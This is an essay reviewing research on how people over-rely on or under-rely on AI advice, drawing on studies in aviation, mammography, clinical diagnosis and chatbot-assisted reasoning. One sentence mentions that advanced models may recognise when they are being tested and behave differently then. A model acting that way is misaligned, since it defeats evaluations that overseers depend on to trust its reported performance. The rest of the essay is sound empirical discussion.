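Real data also show a pattern close to the 82-out-of-100 case. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake hotel reviews. The AI was right 77 percent of the time. When it contradicted people, they adopted its answer in only 34 percent of the cases where it was right and kept their own in 80 percent of the cases where it was wrong.

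We can use these averages to estimate what happens in 100 typical cases. The person and the AI are both right in 56 and both wrong in 10. Only the AI is right in 21, and only the person is right in 13. If people always keep their answer when the AI agrees with it, they end up with the AI's answer in about 76 cases, almost exactly as often as the AI is right. Yet they get only about 74 right, fewer than the 77 they would get by always following the AI.

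Whether these people rely on AI too much or too little depends on how one counts:

| | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Among all the AI's outputs | 55% | 18% |
| Only where the AI contradicted the person | 20% | 66% |

The first row includes the ten cases in which both were wrong. In these cases, the person ended up with the same wrong answer as the AI, but the AI did not cause the error. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore measures only cases in which the person's first answer differs from the AI's. Among these cases, "relative self-reliance" is the share of right first answers that people kept (here 80 percent), and "relative AI reliance" is the share of wrong first answers that they corrected (here 34 percent).

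Both rows are useful. A hospital manager who wants to know how many of the AI's errors reach patients needs the first row, because an error is no better for the patient if the doctor had already made the same mistake independently. A designer who wants to change how doctors respond to advice needs the second, which in this case indicates that doctors are too stubborn. Filling in the second row requires recording people's answers before they see the AI's. Researchers often do this, but outside studies few people write down a diagnosis before asking a chatbot for one.

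### How often is often enough?

All of these rates treat every mistake as equally serious. To decide whether relying on a system is worthwhile, one also needs to know what a right output gains and what a wrong one costs, both compared with doing without it. Call the benefit *B*, the harm *H* and the chance that the output is right *p*. On average, relying gains *pB* and loses (1 − *p*)*H*, so it pays only if

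*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*).

Take a system that judges photographs of moles and is right 90 percent of the time. A clinic might use it to decide whom a dermatologist sees first, when everyone will be seen within a week. If a right output does about as much good as a wrong one does harm, the threshold is 50 percent and the clinic should use it. The clinic might also use it to send people home without an appointment. Each right output now saves a short visit, but a wrong one can leave a melanoma untreated. If that is 99 times as bad as the visit is costly, the threshold is 99 percent, and the same system is not nearly good enough. (A fuller calculation would separate missed cancers from false alarms, which do different amounts of harm.)

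Whether someone should rely on a chatbot also depends on what advice they could get without it. For someone who can easily see a doctor, bad advice from a chatbot may replace good advice. Someone who can't afford a doctor might otherwise get no advice, so right advice may help them more and wrong advice may harm them less. Two patients can therefore be equally well informed about a chatbot's reliability when only one of them can sensibly rely on it.

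The stakes also affect how carefully people check. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reports that people are less likely to over-rely on AI when a right answer matters a lot to them, as when they want to avoid sending their boss an unprofessional email, than when they are judging the mood of a tweet. Twenty of its 22 experiments used people without expertise in the task or in AI, and in about half, the researchers acknowledged that the task had little to do with participants' own work or interests. The experiments may therefore overestimate over-reliance among professionals for whom mistakes have consequences, though time pressure at work could increase it.

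### Too much reliance or reliance on the wrong answers?

If the mole clinic's staff cannot spot the system's errors and use it only to order the queue, their best policy is to follow it every time, but their over-reliance rate will then be 100 percent. The rate depends on how each decision turned out, which the staff could not know when they made it.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that this way of counting has led researchers into a contradiction. In many experiments, people with an AI adviser do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should have followed its advice more. But researchers trace most of the loss to people accepting wrong advice, which suggests that they should have followed it less.

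Guo and colleagues' solution is to separate how often people follow the AI from how well they choose when to follow it. They define the level of reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own. They then compare the person's score, *S*, with the scores of three imaginary decision-makers:

- *R*₀ is the score for always using the AI's answers or always using the person's own, whichever does better.
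- *R* is the score of a perfectly rational decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, knows how likely each answer is to be right, and picks the better one.
- *R*ₘ is the score of an equally rational decision-maker who has to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person does.

The most anyone could gain by combining the two sets of answers is *R* − *R*₀, which is the unit of measurement. Reliance loss, the loss from following the AI too much or too little, is (*R* − *R*ₘ)/(*R* − *R*₀). Discrimination loss, the loss from following it on the wrong occasions, is (*R*ₘ − *S*)/(*R* − *R*₀).

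Suppose a person and an AI each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly and disagree on 20, where each is right on ten, and that the questions contain enough clues for a perfect reasoner to tell who is right. Then *R*₀ is 90 and *R* is 100. The person follows the AI on 12 of the 20 disagreements, and the AI is right on only six of those 12, so *S* is 90. A perfect reasoner who had to follow the AI 12 times would follow it on the ten questions it got right and two it got wrong, so *R*ₘ is 98. Reliance loss is 0.2 and discrimination loss is 0.8. Persuading the person to follow the AI ten times instead of 12 would not improve *S* if they still chose at random.

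Guo and colleagues found much the same pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from a law school admission test. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explaining the AI's answers failed to help because the explanations made people over-rely on the AI. People did follow the AI more than was ideal, but this hurt their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions. Explanations designed to show where the AI was likely to fail would have been more useful than a general warning to trust it less.

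Their other two reanalyses gave different results. In an experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much more accurate than the participants (87 percent against 51, according to Berger and colleagues) that even a perfect reasoner could hardly improve on always following it. The experiment was therefore a poor test of whether people and AI can do better together. In the other experiment, on predicting which offenders would be rearrested, people who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's came closer to the ideal level of reliance but were slightly worse at telling when to follow it. This is a problem for experiments that ask for a first answer to measure reliance, because asking seems to change it.

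The main difficulty with this method is finding *R*. When every case is a different text, researchers can't observe how often the AI is right about cases just like it. Guo and colleagues mostly used an upper estimate that in effect gives the perfect reasoner hindsight, so some of what they call discrimination loss may be unavoidable. They reached the same conclusions with a more cautious estimate that grouped similar cases, which makes the finding about the law test more convincing.

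Signal detection theory offers a simpler way to make the same separation. It treats following right advice as a hit and following wrong advice as a false alarm. The measure *d*′ shows how well people tell the two kinds of advice apart, and *c* shows their general reluctance to take advice. Berger and colleagues' pooled rates were 34 percent for hits and 20 percent for false alarms. By the standard formulas, these give a *d*′ of about 0.4, where zero is guesswork, and a *c* of about 0.6, which means a leaning towards rejection. Their participants therefore told right advice from wrong poorly and were also reluctant to take it. Accuracy alone can hide this kind of leaning. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), people performed about equally well with different designs, but those who received direct recommendations needed less evidence before accepting an answer.

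How well people can tell good advice from bad also depends on the information the system gives them. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) shows mathematically that a less accurate AI can lead to better decisions than a more accurate one if its stated confidence better distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones.

### How reliable is the system, and for whom?

Each of these methods requires someone to know how often the system is right. Researchers usually know because they choose questions with recorded answers, but the system's score on those questions may not match its accuracy in actual use. The hotel-review AI, for instance, scored 87 percent on reviews from the same collection that its makers had used to train it. Paid workers on a crowdworking site wrote the fake reviews in that collection, which covered 20 Chicago hotels. The score is therefore weak evidence of how well the AI would detect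 fakes written by a professional, or fake reviews of restaurants.

In Bean and colleagues' trial, language models did far better alone than when members of the public used them, and over-reliance and under-reliance rates would not have fully explained the gap. Many users left out important information at first, so the models had to answer a harder question than the one in the complete written scenarios. A developer who wants to know how a medical chatbot will perform therefore has to test it with patients typing in their own words. Newer models may cope better with incomplete descriptions, but testing them on the complete scenarios would not show whether they do.

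A system's reliability can also differ greatly between groups, even when its average is high. Suppose a system is right in 90 of 100 cases overall, but in 78 of 80 for one group of patients and only 12 of 20 for another. A doctor who expects it to be right 90 percent of the time for everyone will trust it too little for the first group and too much for the second. Reliability is hardest to measure for small groups. With 12 right out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 80 percent.

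For the same reason, confirming that a system meets a high standard takes a lot of testing. To be 95 percent confident that a system meets the mole clinic's threshold of 99 percent, a tester would need about 300 cases in a row without an error.

A test result also applies only to the version tested. A company can replace the model behind a chatbot without changing the product's name. The new model may be better at most tasks and worse at a few, and users may not notice. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with assistants that were always right, always wrong or right half the time. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to rely on the good assistants more than the bad ones. Without that feedback, the always-wrong assistant persuaded people 48 percent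 of the time, compared with 38 percent for the always-right one. An experiment that provides feedback may therefore make people look better calibrated than they will be in everyday use, where wrong answers often go undiscovered.

Some advanced models show signs of recognising when they are being tested. If they behave differently during tests, their results are a poor guide to how they behave in ordinary use.

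### When nobody knows the right answer

People ask chatbots whether to change careers or leave a partner, but these questions have no known correct answers to check the advice against. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that researchers have applied the idea of calibrated trust to decisions it does not fit. In their example, a hiker reaches a fork in foggy mountains as a storm approaches, and an AI tool correctly identifies the left path as shorter. The hiker takes it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The hiker was right to believe the tool about which path was shorter, but that does not settle whether taking it was a good decision.

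Benk and Sokol argue that calibration makes three assumptions that often fail outside the laboratory. The first is that somebody can tell which outputs are correct. The second is that the standard for judging them stays fixed, though a conversation with an AI may change what the user wants. The third is that the goals and options are already known. The hiker could also have waited, turned back or asked someone more experienced, but asking how far to trust the tool brings none of these options to mind. Benk and Sokol direct the objection at Guo and colleagues in particular, whose perfect reasoner needs known payoffs and a fixed set of choices.

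They accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems, which include many of the most important uses. A biopsy can determine whether a mole was cancerous, and a lawyer can look up whether a case exists. For such tasks, the objection does not undermine the measures in this section.

The hiker's case also seems less damaging than it first appears. The tool was reliable at finding the shorter path, but the hiker needed the safer one. Jacovi and colleagues' idea of a contract covers this, since a system can deserve trust for finding short paths but not for finding safe ones. Benk and Sokol could answer that someone still has to notice that safety matters more than distance, and that measuring reliance on the tool's answers would never reveal a failure to notice. That is true, so a good calibration score should not be taken as evidence of a good decision.

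Their objection is strongest when the AI helps form the person's goals. If someone asks a chatbot whether to leave their job and gradually adopts its view of what a good career is, they may end up satisfied by a standard the chatbot gave them. Setting *B* and *H* then requires first deciding whether to use the person's old values or the new ones.

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, agree that the older measures do not work for chatbots, because a long conversation has no single moment at which the user accepts or rejects advice, and an answer may be partly right. They suggest judging reliance by its outcome. Someone who relied on a chatbot and did not reach their goal over-relied on it. Someone who failed without it under-relied if they would have succeeded only with its help. This is practical, but it confuses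 bad luck with bad judgement. If a slippery path kept the hiker from reaching their goal, they would count as having over-relied on a correct answer. The method also needs a goal that stays the same, so it does not help with the career case.

Researchers can plant known errors in a chatbot's answers and count how many users catch them, or record whether people open the sources it cites. Even a conversation about leaving a job contains checkable claims, such as what other employers pay or how much notice the contract requires. Standard methods can measure over-reliance and under-reliance on those claims, but they don't measure the choice of what to value in a career.

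## When do people follow AI that is wrong?

Researchers were deliberately putting errors in machines' advice long before chatbots existed. In the 1990s, airlines were adding computers to cockpits, partly to reduce human error, and aviation psychologists wanted to know whether these computers also led people to make new kinds of errors.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people's performance on a simulated flight task with and without a computerised aid. Skitka's NASA report, *Automation*, gives the details. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and four gauges. Over eight short flights, they also had to press a button in response to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. The researchers warned them that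 the aid could be wrong and said that the map and gauges were always right.

The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on another six, which allowed two kinds of mistake:

- An omission error is missing something because the aid did not report it. Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 3 percent of the same events.
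- A commission error is following a wrong prompt despite other evidence. Students with the aid did this 65 percent of the time, and only one of them never did it.

Students with the aid still did better overall, giving 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for students without it. They got about 11 more events right where the aid worked and about six fewer where it failed. The aid was therefore worth having if every event mattered equally, but perhaps not if one of its failures had involved an engine fire.

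The students over-relied on the aid even though, by one measure, they under-trusted it. On average, they guessed that it announced 81 percent of events, when it actually announced 94 percent.

Professional pilots made similar mistakes in a trial described in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Before they flew a simulated route from Los Angeles to San Francisco, researchers reminded them of five signs of an engine fire besides the warning system's message. When the system falsely reported a fire, nearly all of them shut down an engine. Yet in a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

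They may have believed they had checked. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots describing their decisions in such simulations tended to "remember" absent cues that they would have expected to see.

### From cockpits to clinics

In 2012, Goddard and colleagues published a systematic review of studies of medical software and automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, which quotes the review, reports that the bias is fairly common in both experiments and medical practice. Confidence in the system, heavy workloads, complex tasks and lack of time make it more likely. Various measures reduce it, but none reliably removes it.

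How often wrong advice changes a decision depends on what researchers count. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a study in which clinicians abandoned their own correct decision for a computer's wrong advice in 6 percent of cases. That is far below the students' 65 percent, but it excludes clinicians who accepted wrong advice without first reaching the right answer.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen et al., 2023) tested whether experience protects people from following wrong AI suggestions. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

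| Radiologists | Ratings correct when the suggestion was right | Ratings correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists read more than twice as many images correctly as the least experienced, but still misread more than half. As Diagnostic Imaging's *New Study AI Bias and Mammography Assessment* notes, nobody read the images without AI, so some of the 12 may have been hard to read even without a wrong suggestion. The experiment also provides little evidence about the quality of mammography AI, then or now, because the researchers chose the errors.

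A small July 2026 study of a commercial AI tool provides the missing comparison. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, Yan Chen and colleagues had ten readers interpret 60 mammography cases alone and then, six weeks later, with the tool. For cancers the tool missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 percent alone to 39 percent with the tool. These additional misses are omission errors, like those of the students who stopped watching their gauges.

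The tool's false alarms had the opposite effect. Readers correctly cleared 39 percent of the healthy cases that the tool had flagged, compared with 21 percent when they read the same cases alone. This may be because the tool also displayed a suspicion score, and a low score reassured readers about something that would otherwise have worried them. In one healthy case, six of ten readers marked something suspicious when working alone, but only two did with the tool, whose highest score for that case was 35 percent.

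### Wrong advice from language models

Unlike a cockpit warning, a chatbot's advice usually comes only when people ask for it, and they can also ask for reasons. One might expect doctors who know these models' failure modes to consult them selectively and read the answers critically.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested this with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (using GPT-4o, a 2024 model) as well as the usual references. For half the doctors, chosen at random, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

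Doctors given error-free ChatGPT recommendations averaged 85 percent on diagnostic reasoning, while those given recommendations with errors planted in three of six cases averaged 73 percent. Their first-choice diagnoses were right in 91 and 76 percent of cases, respectively. After statistical adjustment, the gaps were 14 and 18 percentage points. If the averages cover all six cases and the errors did no harm in the other three, the gaps on the three faulty cases were about twice as large. The averages also include doctors who never looked at the advice, because only about 70 percent of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

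*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) studied the same problem in ordinary reasoning. Across three experiments, 1,372 people worked on puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the question is how much the ball costs. Many people say ten cents, but the right answer is five cents.

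In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot, also based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation either way. People consulted it on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 93 percent of its right answers and 80 percent of its wrong ones. People working alone got 46 percent of the questions right. People with access to the chatbot correctly answered 71 percent of the questions on which it was accurate and 32 percent of those on which it was not.

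Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. They contrast it with deliberately handing over part of a task, such as by using a calculator. People with the chatbot also rated their confidence higher, at 77 out of 100 on average compared with 65 for people without it, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

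The 80 percent figure probably includes many people who would have given the same tempting answer without the chatbot, so the fall in accuracy from 46 to 32 percent is a better measure of the harm. If the chatbot affected only the questions on which people consulted it, accuracy on those questions fell by about 27 points, which is a large effect for advice that people were free to ignore.

### Why do people stop checking?

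The simplest reason people follow AI that is wrong is that checking it takes effort and usually finds no mistake, especially when the system is good. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports that highly accurate automation is known to increase automation bias, which makes clinicians less able to notice when it fails.

Suppose an AI makes 100 errors in every 1,000 outputs, and its users, who have learned to be wary, catch 80 percent of them, so 20 get through. A new version makes only ten errors per 1,000 outputs. Its users see so few that they mostly stop looking and catch only 10 percent, so nine get through. The AI makes a tenth as many errors, but the number of uncaught errors has only fallen from 20 to nine.

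If a system makes *e* errors and users catch a share *c* of them, *e*(1 − *c*) errors get through. If the new version had made 30 errors per 1,000 with the same lax checking, 27 would have got through, more than before the improvement. But once the system makes fewer than 20 errors per 1,000, users who check nothing let through fewer errors than they did when they carefully checked the old version.

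Checking less can also be reasonable. If each check takes a minute and catches 80 percent of errors, checking 1,000 outputs of the old version takes 12.5 minutes per error caught. The same work on the new version catches only eight errors, at more than two hours each. That time may be well worth spending on drug doses but not on restaurant recommendations. The rates in this example are invented, and the experiments do not show how steeply checking falls in practice as systems improve.

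People sometimes look at the evidence and fail to take it in, so less effort is only part of the explanation. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes participants who accepted advice after opening information that showed it was wrong. Chen and colleagues' eye-tracking data seem to fit this. When the tool had missed a cancer, readers' eyes settled on points in the image 0.44 times per second, for 0.54 seconds at a time, compared with 0.47 times per second and 0.56 seconds when they read alone. These differences seem too small to explain why detection fell by almost half.

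People may also feel that the machine has taken over part of the job. Among Skitka's students, those who agreed that the aid let them offload responsibility tended to follow more of its wrong prompts, with a correlation of 0.66. Skitka compares this to social loafing, the tendency to work less hard in a group than alone.

A 2026 review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reports that people also defer more to an algorithm when its output is harder to verify. This is unfortunate because people often turn to AI for questions they cannot easily answer themselves.

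In everyday use, people also rarely get the feedback that helped participants in Jones and colleagues' experiment tell good assistants from bad ones. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about false but plausible statements by chatbots. About two thirds of the users had noticed some. One user who hadn't noticed any said, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected". Even people who do notice errors may underestimate how many they have missed.

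The evidence is mixed on time pressure, which most lists of causes include. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, with 485 people, roughly half had only 30 seconds per question. Their accuracy without AI was 33 percent, compared with 47 percent for people with unlimited time. Among those who consulted the chatbot, people with the time limit followed its wrong answers about as often (72 percent) as people without it (75 percent). Since most people followed the wrong answers even with unlimited time, time pressure may have had little room to raise the rate. A time limit on a puzzle also doesn't closely reproduce the pressure of a doctor's overloaded shift.

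### Do expertise, training and incentives help?

Experts are less likely to follow wrong AI, but they sometimes do. The very experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study resisted wrong suggestions better than beginners did, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that juniors and non-specialists agree more often with wrong AI output. This fits the idea that people follow wrong AI more when its output is hard to check, because an expert can judge a case without the aid. Experts can still fail to use what they know, as the pilots who shut down a healthy engine did.

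General ability seems to matter less consistently than trust. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer wrong answers. In the second, test scores did not predict how often people followed the AI, but trust predicted this in both experiments.

Skitka tried several remedies on 144 more students, who worked alone or in pairs. She told one group that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and a second group that they had to. She taught a third group about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. On average, the third group followed 2.6 of the six wrong prompts, compared with 3.8 for the first and 3.3 for the second. None of the training reduced omission errors. Working with a partner or seeing the word "Verify" beside every instruction made no significant difference to either kind of error.

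Commission errors may be easier to train away than omission errors because a wrong prompt gives people something to question. When an aid fails to announce an event, nothing reminds them to look, so they have to watch the gauges constantly, which the aid was supposed to make unnecessary.

In Qazi and colleagues' trial, doctors were still vulnerable to wrong AI advice after 20 hours of training in AI. Every doctor in the trial had this training, so the result cannot show whether untrained doctors would have done worse, although it is sometimes taken to show that training does not work.

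The effect of making people accountable is also uncertain. Mosier and colleagues told pilots that they would be held accountable, but this did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have made them more careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

The best evidence on incentives comes from Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 people. One group received 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after every question whether they had been right. The other group got neither money nor feedback. The table shows the percentage of questions each group answered correctly.

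| | Without AI | AI available and right | AI available but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment or feedback | 42% | 69% | 31% |
| Payment and feedback | 64% | 81% | 46% |

People who consulted the chatbot rejected 42 percent of its wrong answers when they received payment and feedback, compared with 20 percent without them. This is a bigger improvement than most of Skitka's remedies achieved. But payment and feedback also made people much better at solving the puzzles alone, so their accuracy had further to fall when the advice was wrong. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points in the unpaid group and about 19 in the paid group, compared with working alone. The exact gap is uncertain because each person answered only one question without AI. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of payment from that of feedback.

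### Do planted errors predict everyday mistakes?

Shaw, quoted in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender study finds*, calls the experiments "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map". The most obvious difference from everyday use is the error rate. The advice was wrong on 12 percent of events in Skitka's first experiment, 30 percent of mammograms in Dratsch and colleagues' main set, and about half of the questions for participants given flawed chatbot advice. In most workplaces, people who noticed this many errors would soon stop using the system.

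Rarer errors do less harm in total, but people may be more likely to miss each one. Laboratory participants who see an obvious mistake every few minutes have a reason to stay alert that someone who has had 200 good answers in a row lacks. The laboratory figures could therefore underestimate the chance that a person misses a given error.

These estimates could also be too high, because participants have little at stake and often cannot ask a colleague. About 11 percent of respondents in Ryser and colleagues' survey said they deliberately adjust their trust to the situation. "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", one wrote, but otherwise "more like 70-80%". This sounds sensible, but respondents may not do what they describe, since the pilots in the simulator described a more careful policy than the one they followed.

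Clinicians also accept software errors that nobody planted. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, that software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and in 10 percent this led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and anticoagulants. The one-quarter acceptance rate is well below the rates in most of the experiments, but it is still far too high to assume that professionals will catch a machine's mistakes.

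Large trials in practice are more encouraging about the overall effect of AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. With AI, radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, and their reading workload was 44 percent lower. Between screening rounds, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women were diagnosed in the group screened with AI and 1.76 in the group screened without it, a difference small enough to be chance. The rate should have been higher with AI if radiologists had been missing many more cancers because the AI missed them.

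This result is compatible with Chen and colleagues' finding that readers overlook cancers that the AI has missed. Suppose an AI flags 90 of 100 cancers and misses ten. If readers would find 71 percent of those ten alone but only 39 percent with the AI, they would miss about three more cancers when using it. But if the AI also helped them find four more of the other 90, they would find more cancers overall. The tool had missed a larger share of the cancers in Chen and colleagues' test set, 14 of 40, because the researchers wanted to study what happens when it fails. Such experiments can show how people respond to errors, but whether people are better off with the AI also depends on how common the errors are.

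There is less evidence of this kind on chatbots. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some doctors received a chatbot's assessment of their patients before the consultation. The researchers found no systematic difference between these doctors' notes and the notes of doctors who did not receive it, in diagnoses, tests, treatment plans or anything else they examined. They take this as evidence that the doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's assessments. The result is reassuring, but the comparison covered all of the notes together, so if the chatbot was rarely wrong, it would have been hard to detect doctors copying its mistakes.

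Single-session experiments also cannot show how years of using AI affect people's ability to catch its mistakes. Sánchez describes a study of doctors who had begun to use AI routinely in colonoscopy. In procedures without AI, they had found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, 28.4 percent of the time before the change and 22.4 percent after it. This before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, such as a change in the patients. But if AI did cause the decline, doctors who rely on it may gradually lose the skill they need to notice when it is wrong.

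## When do people reject AI that is right?

Simple formulas were outperforming expert judgement long before anyone called them AI. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that forecast outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations, and found that formulas did better than people. A later analysis of 136 studies found that formulas had an average advantage of 10 percent. Experts in these fields tended not to believe such results, and many forecasters still preferred a person's judgement to a better formula.

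Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this preference in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) and tested one explanation for it, that people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In five experiments, 2,367 participants forecast either how well business students had done or how US states ranked by number of departing air passengers. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same information. In most of the experiments, one group first saw how well the model did, another saw how well a person did (usually themselves), a third saw both and a fourth saw neither. Participants then chose whether the model's forecasts or the person's would determine a cash bonus.

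People who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it, although it outperformed people in every experiment. Human forecasts had 15 to 29 percent more error than the model's for the students, and 90 to 97 percent more for the air passengers. Of the 741 people who saw both human and model results, 83 percent saw the model do better. Even they were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform, though in one experiment this difference was small enough to be chance. Seeing a person's mistakes did not make participants significantly less likely to choose that person.

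Some loss of confidence in the model was reasonable. In the first experiment, it missed a student's true percentile rank by about 23 points on average, while someone who ignored the applications and guessed the 50th percentile every time would miss by about 25. Participants had heard that "thoughtful analysts" built the model, and they probably expected better. But the human forecasters did worse than the blind guess, missing by about 27 points, so participants should have lost confidence in themselves too. Most of those who were equally confident in both still bet on the human forecaster.

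Everett and colleagues add that people lose trust especially quickly when an algorithm fails at something they consider easy. This reaction makes sense when judging people, since someone who can't do simple sums will probably struggle with algebra. It makes less sense for AI, which can fail at tasks people find easy and do well at ones they find hard. A mistake on an easy task is still good evidence of how the AI will perform on that task, and a fixed formula will repeat the mistake given the same inputs.

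### When people prefer the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference. Their participants made an estimate, received advice and then made a second estimate. Everyone doing the same task got identical advice, but some heard that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Logg and colleagues measured how far each person moved towards it:

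weight on advice = (second estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If someone guesses that a man weighs 183 pounds, is advised that he weighs 163, and changes the guess to 173, they have given the advice a weight of 50 percent.

| What people estimated | Weight on advice from "an algorithm" | Weight on advice from "other people" |
|---|---|---|
| A man's weight from a photograph | 45% | 30% |
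| A song's place in next week's chart | 37% | 21% |
| How much someone would like a potential date | 38% | 26% |

Logg and colleagues showed the dating experiment to 119 researchers, who on average wrongly predicted that people would give more weight to the human advice.

The two sets of experiments are compatible, because Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make any mistakes. Dietvorst's participants who had seen no results also tended to prefer the model or to have no clear preference. Dietvorst and colleagues' finding was about how people respond after seeing an algorithm err, although many later papers cite it as evidence that people dislike algorithms in general.

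People's willingness to rely on an algorithm also depends on whose judgement is the alternative. Logg and colleagues reused the air passenger task, without showing anyone past results. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88 percent chose the algorithm, compared with 66 percent when it was their own estimate. Some apparent distrust of algorithms is therefore people's attachment to their own opinions, which also leads them to discount human advice.

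People can prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still rely on it too little. In another experiment, with 671 people, some received advice from one randomly chosen person and others from an algorithm that averaged 314 people's estimates. The best policy was to move one's own estimate about halfway towards the single person's and almost all the way towards the average. Participants moved about a quarter of the way towards the person's estimate and a third of the way towards the algorithm's, so they gave the algorithm more weight but underused its advice by much more.

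### Why do experts discount good advice?

Logg and colleagues also compared 301 members of the public with 70 US national security professionals. The tasks included forecasting whether Britain would start the process of leaving the EU by a certain date. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and when given algorithmic advice, they forecast less accurately than the public did. This result may not be typical of experts, because the advice on one of the three forecasts was badly wrong and the two groups differed in more than expertise.

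In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) had professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions. Access to the predictions did not consistently improve their diagnoses. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own and did not account for the overlap between the two.

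To see what too little weight does, suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20 percent chance of pneumonia, which is odds of 1 to 4. The AI then reports a finding that is eight times as likely in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. If this is independent evidence, the odds should rise to 8 to 4, a probability of 67 percent. In general,

new odds = old odds × *L*ʷ,

where *L* is the strength of the AI's evidence (here 8) and *w* is the weight the radiologist gives it. With a weight of 1 the answer is 67 percent, but with a weight of one half it is only 41 percent, and a radiologist who treats anything above 50 percent would send the patient home.

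If the AI is reacting to the same shadow that already worried the radiologist, its finding is only partly new information, and the radiologist is right to give it a weight below 1. A good reader would therefore discount the AI heavily when it probably relied on the same evidence they did, and much less when it probably relied on something else. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, it would usually be better to assign each case to either a radiologist or the AI than to both.

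This problem extends beyond radiology. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to reduce accuracy when the AI was better than the person, but tended to help when the person was better. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions rather than creating something.

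Those experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so most of the systems they used are far behind current ones. Progress since then may have made the problem worse, because overruling an AI is more often a mistake when the AI is more often right. Berger and colleagues' participants also did slightly worse than the AI alone.

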